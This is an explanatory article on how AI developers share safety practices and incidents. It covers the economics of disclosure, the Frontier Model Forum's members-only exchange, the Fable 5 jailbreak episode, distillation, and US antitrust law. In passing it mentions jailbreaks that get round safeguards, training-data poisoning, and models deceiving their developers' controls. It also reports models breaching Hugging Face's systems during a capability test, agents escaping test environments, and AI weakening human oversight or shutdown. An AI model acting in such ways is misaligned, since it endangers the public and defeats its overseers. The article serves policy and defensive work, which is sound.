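# Shared industry platforms for AI developers to disclose safety practices and incidents

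## What a shared disclosure platform is and why companies hesitate to use one

A shared disclosure platform is a standing arrangement through which several artificial intelligence (AI) developers disclose safety practices or incidents under common rules. Some platforms are exchanges open only to member companies. Others are questionnaires that a government or research group periodically sends out, or agreements to report certain events to a common body. Most involve frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies can see failures in their own systems that outsiders cannot, and because they build those systems in similar ways, a weakness that one company finds may well exist in the others' systems.

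A company can disclose its safety practices or a specific incident. A practice disclosure describes how a developer tests, secures and governs its models, and the company can make one whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident disclosure reports a particular event, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. A company can take its time writing a practice disclosure and have its lawyers review every line. An incident disclosure is harder to make because the company has to admit that something failed, often before it knows why.

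### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six large AI companies, distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among companies and others. Incident reporting means notifying a designated recipient, within a set time, that a defined event has happened. The Forum envisions governments as the recipient, though a private body can fill the role if companies agree to notify it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it.

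| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After the event, within a fixed period | In real time, once someone has identified the event |
| Direction | Several directions | One direction, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
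| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

A single event can call for response, reporting and information sharing. For example, a developer might find that someone has tricked its model into helping with a cyberattack. The developer responds by closing the account and fixing the safeguard. If the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, the developer must also report it to an authority. It shares information by describing the trick to other developers so that they can test it on their own models.

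Usage varies. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, uses "incident sharing" for incidents and near misses and reserves "information sharing" for methods and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum's distinction matters more in practice, because it depends on who has a duty to whom. The Forum warns that if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report, companies will sensibly limit what they say there. It would leave most near misses to voluntary channels and keep mandatory reporting for events above a clear threshold. Its members are the companies subject to mandatory reporting, so they have their own reasons to want that threshold high. In slides for a US government workshop two days after the brief, the Forum added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

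Existing definitions of an AI incident leave out many near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions and finds that the 2024 one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, lists four kinds of reportable event. Three require actual harm, and the fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Competitors will learn of other near misses only if a company volunteers them.

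### The choices that shape a platform

The first decision is who can join, because it settles many of the others. Companies in a small, similar group can trust one another more easily, but such a group excludes developers that may have the same faults and fewer staff to find them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes admitting any frontier developer but sharing information only with those that contribute it.

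A platform needs a custodian to receive and keep what participants disclose. This may be a trade association, a government agency or an independent organisation. It needs enough security to keep the disclosures secret and enough expertise to understand them, and a careless custodian can cause a platform to fail. In January 2003 the firm Next Generation Software Services stopped working with CERT, a US-sponsored centre for reporting computer security flaws, claiming that CERT had passed the firm's reports to third parties.

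Disclosures may go to members alone, to the parties an incident affects, to regulators or to the public, and the audience can vary with the material. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, only governments would see how a developer trains its models, but accounts of risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and independent experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured similar tiers, partly because a detailed account of how an AI system might cause harm can serve as instructions for causing it. A custodian can also widen the audience by de-identifying reports, which means removing details that would show who made them or whom they concern.

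Disclosure also needs a trigger, which can be an event, a scheduled date or a disclosure request. A disclosure request is a question or set of questions that developers are expected to answer, such as a questionnaire, letter or reporting template. The usual measure of a request's success is its response rate, the share of recipients who answer, although a company can answer without disclosing much.

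If a member stays silent, a platform may do nothing, publish the names of those that did not answer, cut them off from what others share, or fine them. A self-regulatory body, which is an organisation that an industry sets up to make rules for its members and perhaps to check or punish them, has more of these options than a loose exchange does. Penalties only work if someone can tell that a member is withholding information. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent company manages its risks well or not at all. The problem is worse for incidents, because a member with none to report looks the same as one that is hiding them.

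### Why a company would rather keep quiet

A developer that discovers a fault can fix it without telling anyone, so disclosure adds little to its own safety. Disclosure benefits the public and competitors, who can check for the same fault, while the developer bears the disadvantages.

According to Kolt and colleagues, a report may give away commercial secrets, damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. No developer wants to take these risks without some assurance that its competitors will take them too. The risk of lawsuits may also affect how companies investigate incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes how firms in cyber insurance cases have buried forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and predicts that AI firms will do the same. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also lists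 antitrust concerns and contractual restrictions as barriers.

Two developers deciding whether to share can face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gains 5 (in arbitrary units) when the other shares and loses 2 by sharing. If both share, each ends up with 3, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. Each developer is therefore better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever the other does. In a single round, both withhold and miss the 3 that each could have had.

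But developers deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose they both share until one withholds, after which neither shares again. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Sharing throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while withholding is worth 5 immediately and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/5. This threshold is what a developer loses by sharing divided by what it gains from receiving. Mutual silence is also stable, so even patient developers may never start sharing.

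The weight δ depends on a company's patience, but it also falls if the company doubts that the platform will last or expects to get so far ahead that it will have nothing to learn from its rivals. The calculation assumes that each developer notices immediately when the other withholds information. If it notices one round late, the developer that withholds gets the payoff of 5 twice, and the threshold for δ rises to the square root of 2/5, about 0.63.

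Suppose each company's lawyers value the risk of a lawsuit at 4, so that sharing costs 6. Each developer then loses 1 per round even when the other shares faithfully. Adding more rounds doesn't help, because neither developer would lose anything if sharing ended. The same is true for any cost above 5. Costs somewhat below 5 also make sharing harder to sustain. At a cost of 4, the threshold is already 4/5.

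Anonymity reduces the reputational harm from disclosure. If reputation accounts for 1 of the original 2 units a company loses by disclosing, de-identification halves the loss and lowers the threshold to 1/5. In a single round, members still stay silent. Anonymity can also backfire, because the threat to stop sharing with silent members is weaker when other members cannot identify them. A custodian that knows the names can avoid this problem by tracking who contributes. Kolt and colleagues would give identified reports to trusted government bodies and de-identified ones to other developers, though they concede that rivals may sometimes guess the source from the tests a report describes.

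A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects those who disclose in a specified way from some penalty or liability. In the calculation, it removes the 4 of legal risk, which brings the loss from sharing back down from 6 to 2 and makes repeated sharing possible again. Developers still have no reason to share in a single round, because the other 2 remains. The term can also mean protection for outside researchers who report a flaw in someone else's product, as *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes. This protection does not help a developer deciding whether to disclose its own failure.

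Penalties for silence make withholding less attractive but leave the burden of sharing unchanged. A penalty above 2 makes sharing the better choice even in one round, if someone can detect the silence. With the legal risk still in place, the penalty would have to exceed 6, and each developer would then lose 6 to gain 5. A company would leave such a platform if it could. The law can require it to stay, but a voluntary agreement can keep it only if the benefits of membership outweigh the burdens. Kolt and colleagues propose a voluntary version, a bond that developers pay on joining and get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. These measures can be combined. In a discussion of incident reporting for AI agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation law combines a duty to report with de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the reporter.

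Under a reciprocity rule, only contributors receive what others share, so a developer that stays silent while its partner shares gets 0 instead of 5. Sharing becomes the best reply to a partner that shares (3 against 0), but silence is still the best reply to a silent partner. Each developer therefore needs confidence that the other will share. OpenAI made a similar point about safety precautions in general when it presented an early paper on cooperation, saying that developers are more likely to take them if they are confident that competitors will do the same. The custodian also has to judge whether each contribution is worth anything, because an empty report takes little effort and would otherwise be enough to gain access.

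### What economists found about sharing security information

Economists studied a closely related problem two decades ago. From 1998 the US government encouraged industries to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where competing firms tell one another about attacks on their computers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can have the same structure as those in information security, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests an ISAC for frontier AI.

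Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each set their security spending to minimise the total of that spending and their expected loss from a breach. When a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest version, sharing leaves both firms exactly as secure as before, but each spends less. If each would spend 10 alone, and half of each firm's spending carries over to the other, each spends about 6.7. In more general versions, total costs still fall, but security can go up or down. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its risk of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent.

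But when each firm can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. Unlike the two-developer example, the model includes no lawsuits or embarrassment. Sharing fails because when one firm shares more, the other needs to spend less on its own security, and then has less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues show that a charge could fix this if each member paid for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy. But the organisation would have to know every member's losses and vulnerabilities, which members are reluctant to disclose. The paper had little evidence on real behaviour. In a 2002 magazine survey, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC.

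Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by accounting for how customers respond. In their model, two firms sell competing products and choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share before they set prices. Sharing may put buyers off if word of a breach leaks, but it can also reassure them that the industry is dealing with its weaknesses, which raises demand for both products. If that gain is large enough, the firms share voluntarily, and each firm's sharing encourages the other to share and invest more.

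Under the model's assumptions, larger firms share more, and so do firms whose products are close substitutes. In the second case, sharing increases demand for the rival's product, so the rival raises its price and the sharing firm faces less pressure to cut its own. If one firm commits to sharing first, the other shares more in response. Even so, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and they fall even further short of what would be best for society. If sharing instead lowered demand for the rival's product, neither firm would share at all in the symmetric equilibrium. And if shared knowledge reduces the rival's cost per unit sold, the rival can undercut the firm that shared it, which weakens the motive to share.

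How far this optimism applies to AI developers depends largely on whether customers reward openness. *Unmitigated?* argues that companies disclosing AI risks currently gain little credit and may even invite criticism. The paper covers public statements by large companies of all sorts, so it is indirect evidence about frontier developers. In a members-only exchange, customers also see little beyond the fact that a company has joined.

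*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how AI developers time their releases. Two firms decide whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or to test it and wait. An early release wins a larger share of the market, and it also shows everyone whether the system is safe. The more alike the two systems are, the more the rival learns from that release. Competition can therefore push both firms to release too early, or it can lead each to wait in the hope that the other will release first. The security models describe similar free-riding, but in this model the market learns the outcome of a release automatically, so a firm that finds a danger has no choice about whether to disclose it.

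## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange between member companies

The Frontier Model Forum maintains a private channel for its six members to warn one another about weaknesses in AI models, attacks on them and the models' dangerous abilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed the voluntary agreement behind the channel in March 2025.

### From mandate to agreement

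Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. From the start, the Forum had a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and other interested parties. It took 20 months to produce an agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, the Forum spent the last year of that period working out with members' technical experts and lawyers what companies could share and what legal protection they needed, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another.

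In the meantime, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other member companies to hear the main lessons from several jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards) that Anthropic was publishing, and from OpenAI's published reports on people misusing its models. This was easier because both companies had chosen to make the material public anyway, so they lost very little by sharing it with rivals.

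The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety work, and clearly intends to contribute to the Forum. The board consists of one employee from each of the six members. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. This revenue also has to fund the Forum's technical reports and standards work.

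### What members may share, and what they may do with it

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way of poisoning a model's training data so that it misbehaves later. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. For example, a member could share technical traces that identify a group trying to break in. The third is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a new model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon.

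Only the first two resemble what companies in other industries tell one another about computer security. A capability of concern can be something that a company's newest model turns out to be able to do, even if no flaw or attacker is involved. Competitors would most like to know about these same capabilities.

The agreement therefore limits how recipients can use what they learn. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses.

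| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Train models to close known safety gaps, for instance on synthetic examples |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures against specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
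| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Revise internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

A recipient may not use a rival's disclosure to make its own product more capable or to win customers. This restriction is harder to apply to information about capabilities than to jailbreaks, which are of little use except to attack or defend a model. If a developer discloses that a certain kind of training produced a sudden jump in hacking skill, the recipient's staff cannot forget it when they plan their next model. The Forum's announcement and brief do not describe any audit of how members use the information or any penalty for misuse.

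### How a jailbreak could reach a rival's safeguards

Suppose a researcher at one member company finds a prompt that gets the company's model to write malware, and suspects that the prompt will work on other companies' models too. The agreement clearly covers this discovery, but sharing is voluntary, so someone at the company has to decide whether to share it. The Forum has not said who makes that decision or how.

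If the company goes ahead, it shares the prompt through what the Forum calls its legal and technical infrastructure, which keeps the exchange confidential and protects intellectual property. The Forum has not made public whether members post to a common database, send messages or meet. It says members have shared "jailbreak repositories", which suggests that some jailbreaks arrive in batches rather than as urgent alerts. It also says the exchange connects the teams who build defences, so the prompt probably reaches engineers who can act on it.

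The rules on permitted use allow those engineers to try the prompt on their own model and, if it works, to write variations on it and train the model to refuse them all. They can also add the prompt to the tests that future models must pass. The Forum says that shared information has led to improvements at member companies, but it has not published an example that follows one item from start to finish. These last steps are therefore inferred from the rules and the Forum's general statement about results.

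One jailbreak that a member reported to another is much better documented, though nothing suggests that the report went through the exchange. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers tested Anthropic's Fable 5 model just after its release on 9 June 2026 and found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline.

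Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had therefore given access to no uniquely dangerous capability. The comparison would have interested OpenAI, but neither Anthropic nor Herrera and Nolan mention that it was shared through the Forum's channel.

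Amazon's disclosure was about Anthropic's product, so Anthropic bore almost all of the harm from it, even though Amazon was one of its largest investors. In the two-developer example in the previous section, by contrast, a company is harmed by what it reveals about itself. Companies may find it fairly easy to report flaws in one another's models but much harder to report flaws in their own.

The episode also showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak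 that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

In November the Forum published its own version, which uses four very similar questions. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, published on 10 November, Ferreira (2026) likened it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. A common scale would help the exchange, since an engineer who receives fifty jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the framework as preliminary. The Forum still has to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Five members, not including Meta, supplied statements of support for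 the release.

### Results from the first year

The Forum reported on 16 February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads. It was building datasets to test how models handle these prompts and planned to say more later in the year.

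By May the Forum was making a stronger claim. It called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements "across member firms", but it still did not name a specific improvement.

Neither account gives the number of items members shared or identifies the contributors, so outsiders cannot tell whether some companies take more than they give, as economic models of information sharing predict. The Forum also has not published how long a warning takes to reach other members, and a warning about a jailbreak is much less useful if it arrives after criminals have found the jailbreak. Without a description of what any company changed, it is impossible to judge whether it would have made the same change without the exchange.

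The Forum's examples are mostly vulnerabilities. It says that members shared the information the agreement covers, but it gives no example of a member disclosing a capability of concern to the others. Such disclosures may exist and be too sensitive to describe, but they are also the ones a company has the most commercial reason to avoid.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a published collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum also does not publish summary figures that it could release without revealing how any jailbreak works, such as the number of items in each category, the number of members that contributed and the median time to a fix. With only six members, even these figures might reveal something about who contributed, but the Forum could reduce that risk by reporting once a year.

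For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on the fact that the agreement exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, lists the agreement among its evidence on industry information sharing. This measure doesn't distinguish a member that contributes every week from one that has never contributed.

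### Sharing to stop competitors copying models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carried a Bloomberg report, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. This problem also threatened their profits. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

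Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, which gives the new model many of the old one's abilities at much lower cost. Developers often do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider violates a company's terms of service by sending its model huge numbers of questions to build a rival. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. If one company describes the suspicious accounts and patterns of requests it has seen, others can look for them.

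There is a safety case for this. The Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee in June that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier releases the new model openly, anyone can use it for a cyberattack without a safety system interfering. Foreign governments could also benefit from the abilities their domestic companies have copied.

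The commercial case against unauthorised distillation is at least as clear. US officials estimated that it costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings. The copied models are often cheap enough to draw customers away. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, but that rule does little to separate public safety from commercial interest here, because blocking a suspicious account protects both the public and the company's revenue.

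The usual reasons for silence are also weaker for distillation, and the companies gain more from sharing. Being copied suggests that a company has a good model, so admitting it causes little embarrassment. The three companies were already complaining about distillation in public, and OpenAI had written to Congress about it. They also share an adversary outside the group, so stopping the copying helps each of them without giving one an advantage over the others.

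This is good evidence that competitors will use the channel when they expect to benefit, but much weaker evidence that a developer would use it to admit that its own model had deceived its testers or that someone had stolen its weights. Even on distillation, people familiar with the matter said sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

### Why the Forum wants a narrow channel, separate from reporting

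The Forum restricts the exchange to severe risks specific to frontier AI, above all help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with advanced cyberattacks. It argues that a vague mandate to share anything related to safety would fill the channel with material nobody has time to read, and that important warnings might reach no one because no team had the job of receiving them. With a few defined categories, each company can send the engineers who work on those problems, and they are more likely to keep contributing if what they get back is useful. Meserole made the same case to Congress, urging that information channels focus on "signal rather than volume".

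This is persuasive for jailbreaks, but less so for failures in how a company works. If a developer connects a test environment to the internet by mistake, the model's behaviour in that test might count as a capability of concern. The mistake itself does not resemble any of the examples in the agreement, yet other companies could easily make it too. The exchange also does not appear to focus on harms such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, although the members' products could share that fault.

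The Forum also wants to keep the exchange separate from incident reporting, because companies would say less if speaking there could create a duty to report. Lawyers would probably start vetting what engineers say, and the earliest and least certain warnings would be the first to disappear.

The Forum argues that mandatory reporting has its own problems if the rules are too broad. Authorities could receive so many minor reports that they miss the serious ones, and companies would interpret vague definitions differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. Companies could also submit unreliable accounts if the rules require a full analysis of the cause on a short deadline. The Forum adds that a government that receives a report still needs people who can act on it.

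The modest version of this position is that telling other developers about an event should not by itself create a legal duty. Existing duties would still apply, so a company required to report a theft of model weights would have to do so whether or not it had told its rivals. A more ambitious version would stop authorities from obtaining or using anything a company said in the exchange. That might encourage more candour, but it could also let companies discuss serious failures out of regulators' sight. In its brief, the Forum calls for clearer protections but does not say how far they should go.

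The Fable 5 case suggests that companies have more to fear than legal duties. Herrera and Nolan describe no reporting requirement behind Jassy's call. An informal conversation was enough to alert the government to the finding, and Anthropic's models were offline the following night. A rule separating sharing from reporting would not have prevented that. Members would also need to trust one another not to pass on what they hear, and the Forum has not said whether the agreement restricts what they may tell officials.

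### Who is left out

The exchange excludes most of the people who find jailbreaks and some of the companies that need to know about them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for certain jailbreaks but usually make them sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The first company could pass the warning on through the Forum, but it isn't required to, and only other members would receive it.

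SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not a member of the Forum. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Membership would have given other developers a direct way to contact SpaceXAI's safety staff, though the company could still have ignored reports sent through the exchange.

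Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks from anyone, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so they know the current system well and would have a professional interest in its replacement.

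The Forum defends its small group by arguing that companies need legal protection and trust before they will share anything useful, and that the six members were a sensible place to start. It calls the current arrangement a pilot, and in February 2026 it said it intended to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers. In June Meserole still counted six members, and as of September the Forum's list of publications showed no new member and no trial with outside companies. Three members are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Chinese developers would be especially hard to admit while members use the channel to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

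Governments are also still outside the exchange, although the founding mandate named them. Civil society is outside too, although the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes it when describing that mandate. In May the Forum said it was exploring what it could appropriately share with government partners. Meserole told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, and advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. The Forum has a stake in that advice because it runs one of those channels. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government directly, without involving the Forum, that it would notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test its new safeguards.

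The Forum defends the lack of any duty to share by saying that the exchange depends on trust and that fear of penalties would quickly reduce its value. But there are options between forcing members to share and leaving the choice entirely to them. The Forum already requires applicants to show that they intend to contribute, and it could ask existing members to show that they have done so. A stronger option, which Kolt and colleagues suggest for their own scheme, is to give access only to those who contribute.

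There is no public sign that members used the exchange for the incidents of summer 2026, although these were an obvious occasion to do so. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its preliminary findings on its blog to help defenders understand what had happened, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The Forum's September list of publications includes no statement on this incident or on Fable 5, though members may have discussed both in private. In the Hugging Face case, however, a channel limited to six developers would not have reached security teams at companies that do not develop frontier models, who were among those who most needed the warning.

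## The dispute over antitrust protection for sharing between rivals

Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum compete with one another. They have exchanged information since March 2025 without an antitrust exemption. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In July 2026 two senators proposed an exemption to remove the fear behind this caution. By September, many people had confused their proposal with a much larger request, for permission for developers to slow AI development together.

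### How US law judges exchanges between competitors

US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The worst kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, are called per se violations, and courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason, which means examining the facts of the case and weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

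Most exchanges of information fall under the rule of reason, and purely technical ones are normally lawful. Exchanges about prices, costs, customers and future plans are suspect. A developer that knows its rival won't release a new model before spring has less reason to hurry or to cut its own prices, even if the two never agree on anything. An agreement to delay is riskier, because a court might see it as a restriction of output and treat it as a per se violation.

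Arguing that an agreement between rivals improves safety may not protect it from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a defendant may argue that a restriction helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. One of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The decision matters much less for a warning about a jailbreak, because sharing one doesn't stop anyone from competing.

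These four examples run from clearly safe to clearly risky.

| What developers exchange | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that makes several companies' models write malware, and a filter that blocks it | Very low | The information is technical, and each company decides alone what to do with it |
| An account of how an AI agent escaped from a test environment | Low, with care | The account helps others prevent the same failure, but it may reveal what an unreleased product can do |
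| Test results showing that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, along with its release date | Substantial | The results concern safety, but rivals can adjust their own plans to the date |
| A promise that nobody will release such a model before June | High | The companies have agreed to limit what they sell |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes roughly the same distinction. It compares exchanges about threats, vulnerabilities, incidents and defences to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and treats exchanges about model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as closer to what antitrust law forbids. The Forum's agreement covers capabilities of concern, so its members have to take more care when sharing information about these than about jailbreaks. They can often reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out details that rivals don't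 need. In the third example, rivals could prepare for the danger without knowing the release date.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Companies once had a similar worry about sharing information on ordinary cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, found that lawyers' warnings had made some companies reluctant to share with competitors. The agencies said antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies were giving their own view of the law, and states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

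Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, private organisations do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security argues that the Act made companies far more certain about what was legal, though it may not have changed the rules much.

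According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act also shields companies from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Companies do not lose trade secret protection or legal privilege (the right to keep communications with their lawyers confidential) by sharing information. The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

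How much the 2015 Act helps AI developers depends on the event. If hackers break into a company's network and steal model weights, the Act probably covers a warning about it, because that is a conventional cyberattack. But if a model deceives its testers, there may be no intruder or network breach to report. The sponsors of the 2026 bill say that sharing information about AI threats has no protection equivalent to the Act's.

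The Act's future has become uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the next renewal, which President Trump signed on 3 February after a second short lapse. It applied retroactively from the original expiry date and ran to 30 September. Congress has since extended the Act again, but only until 11 December 2026.

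The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the cyber information sharing law to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and government agencies work together to find and patch software flaws.

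### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version. The Senate text contains two exemptions, although news reports described the bill as a narrow exemption for sharing information.

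The first protection would cover companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, in good faith and exclusively to deal with those risks. The second would cover agreements between companies to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI, exclusively to reduce the same risks. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the danger and the planned restriction, but they would not need the department's approval, and the notice would stay secret.

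Both exemptions apply to six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
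- AI that improves itself in a way that creates any of these dangers
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates any of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

The list covers much more than conventional cybersecurity, but it leaves out many harms to individual users. Copying by an American start-up would count only if it created one of the listed dangers.

A company that relied on either exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Anyone receiving information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. This goes further than the Forum's published rules.

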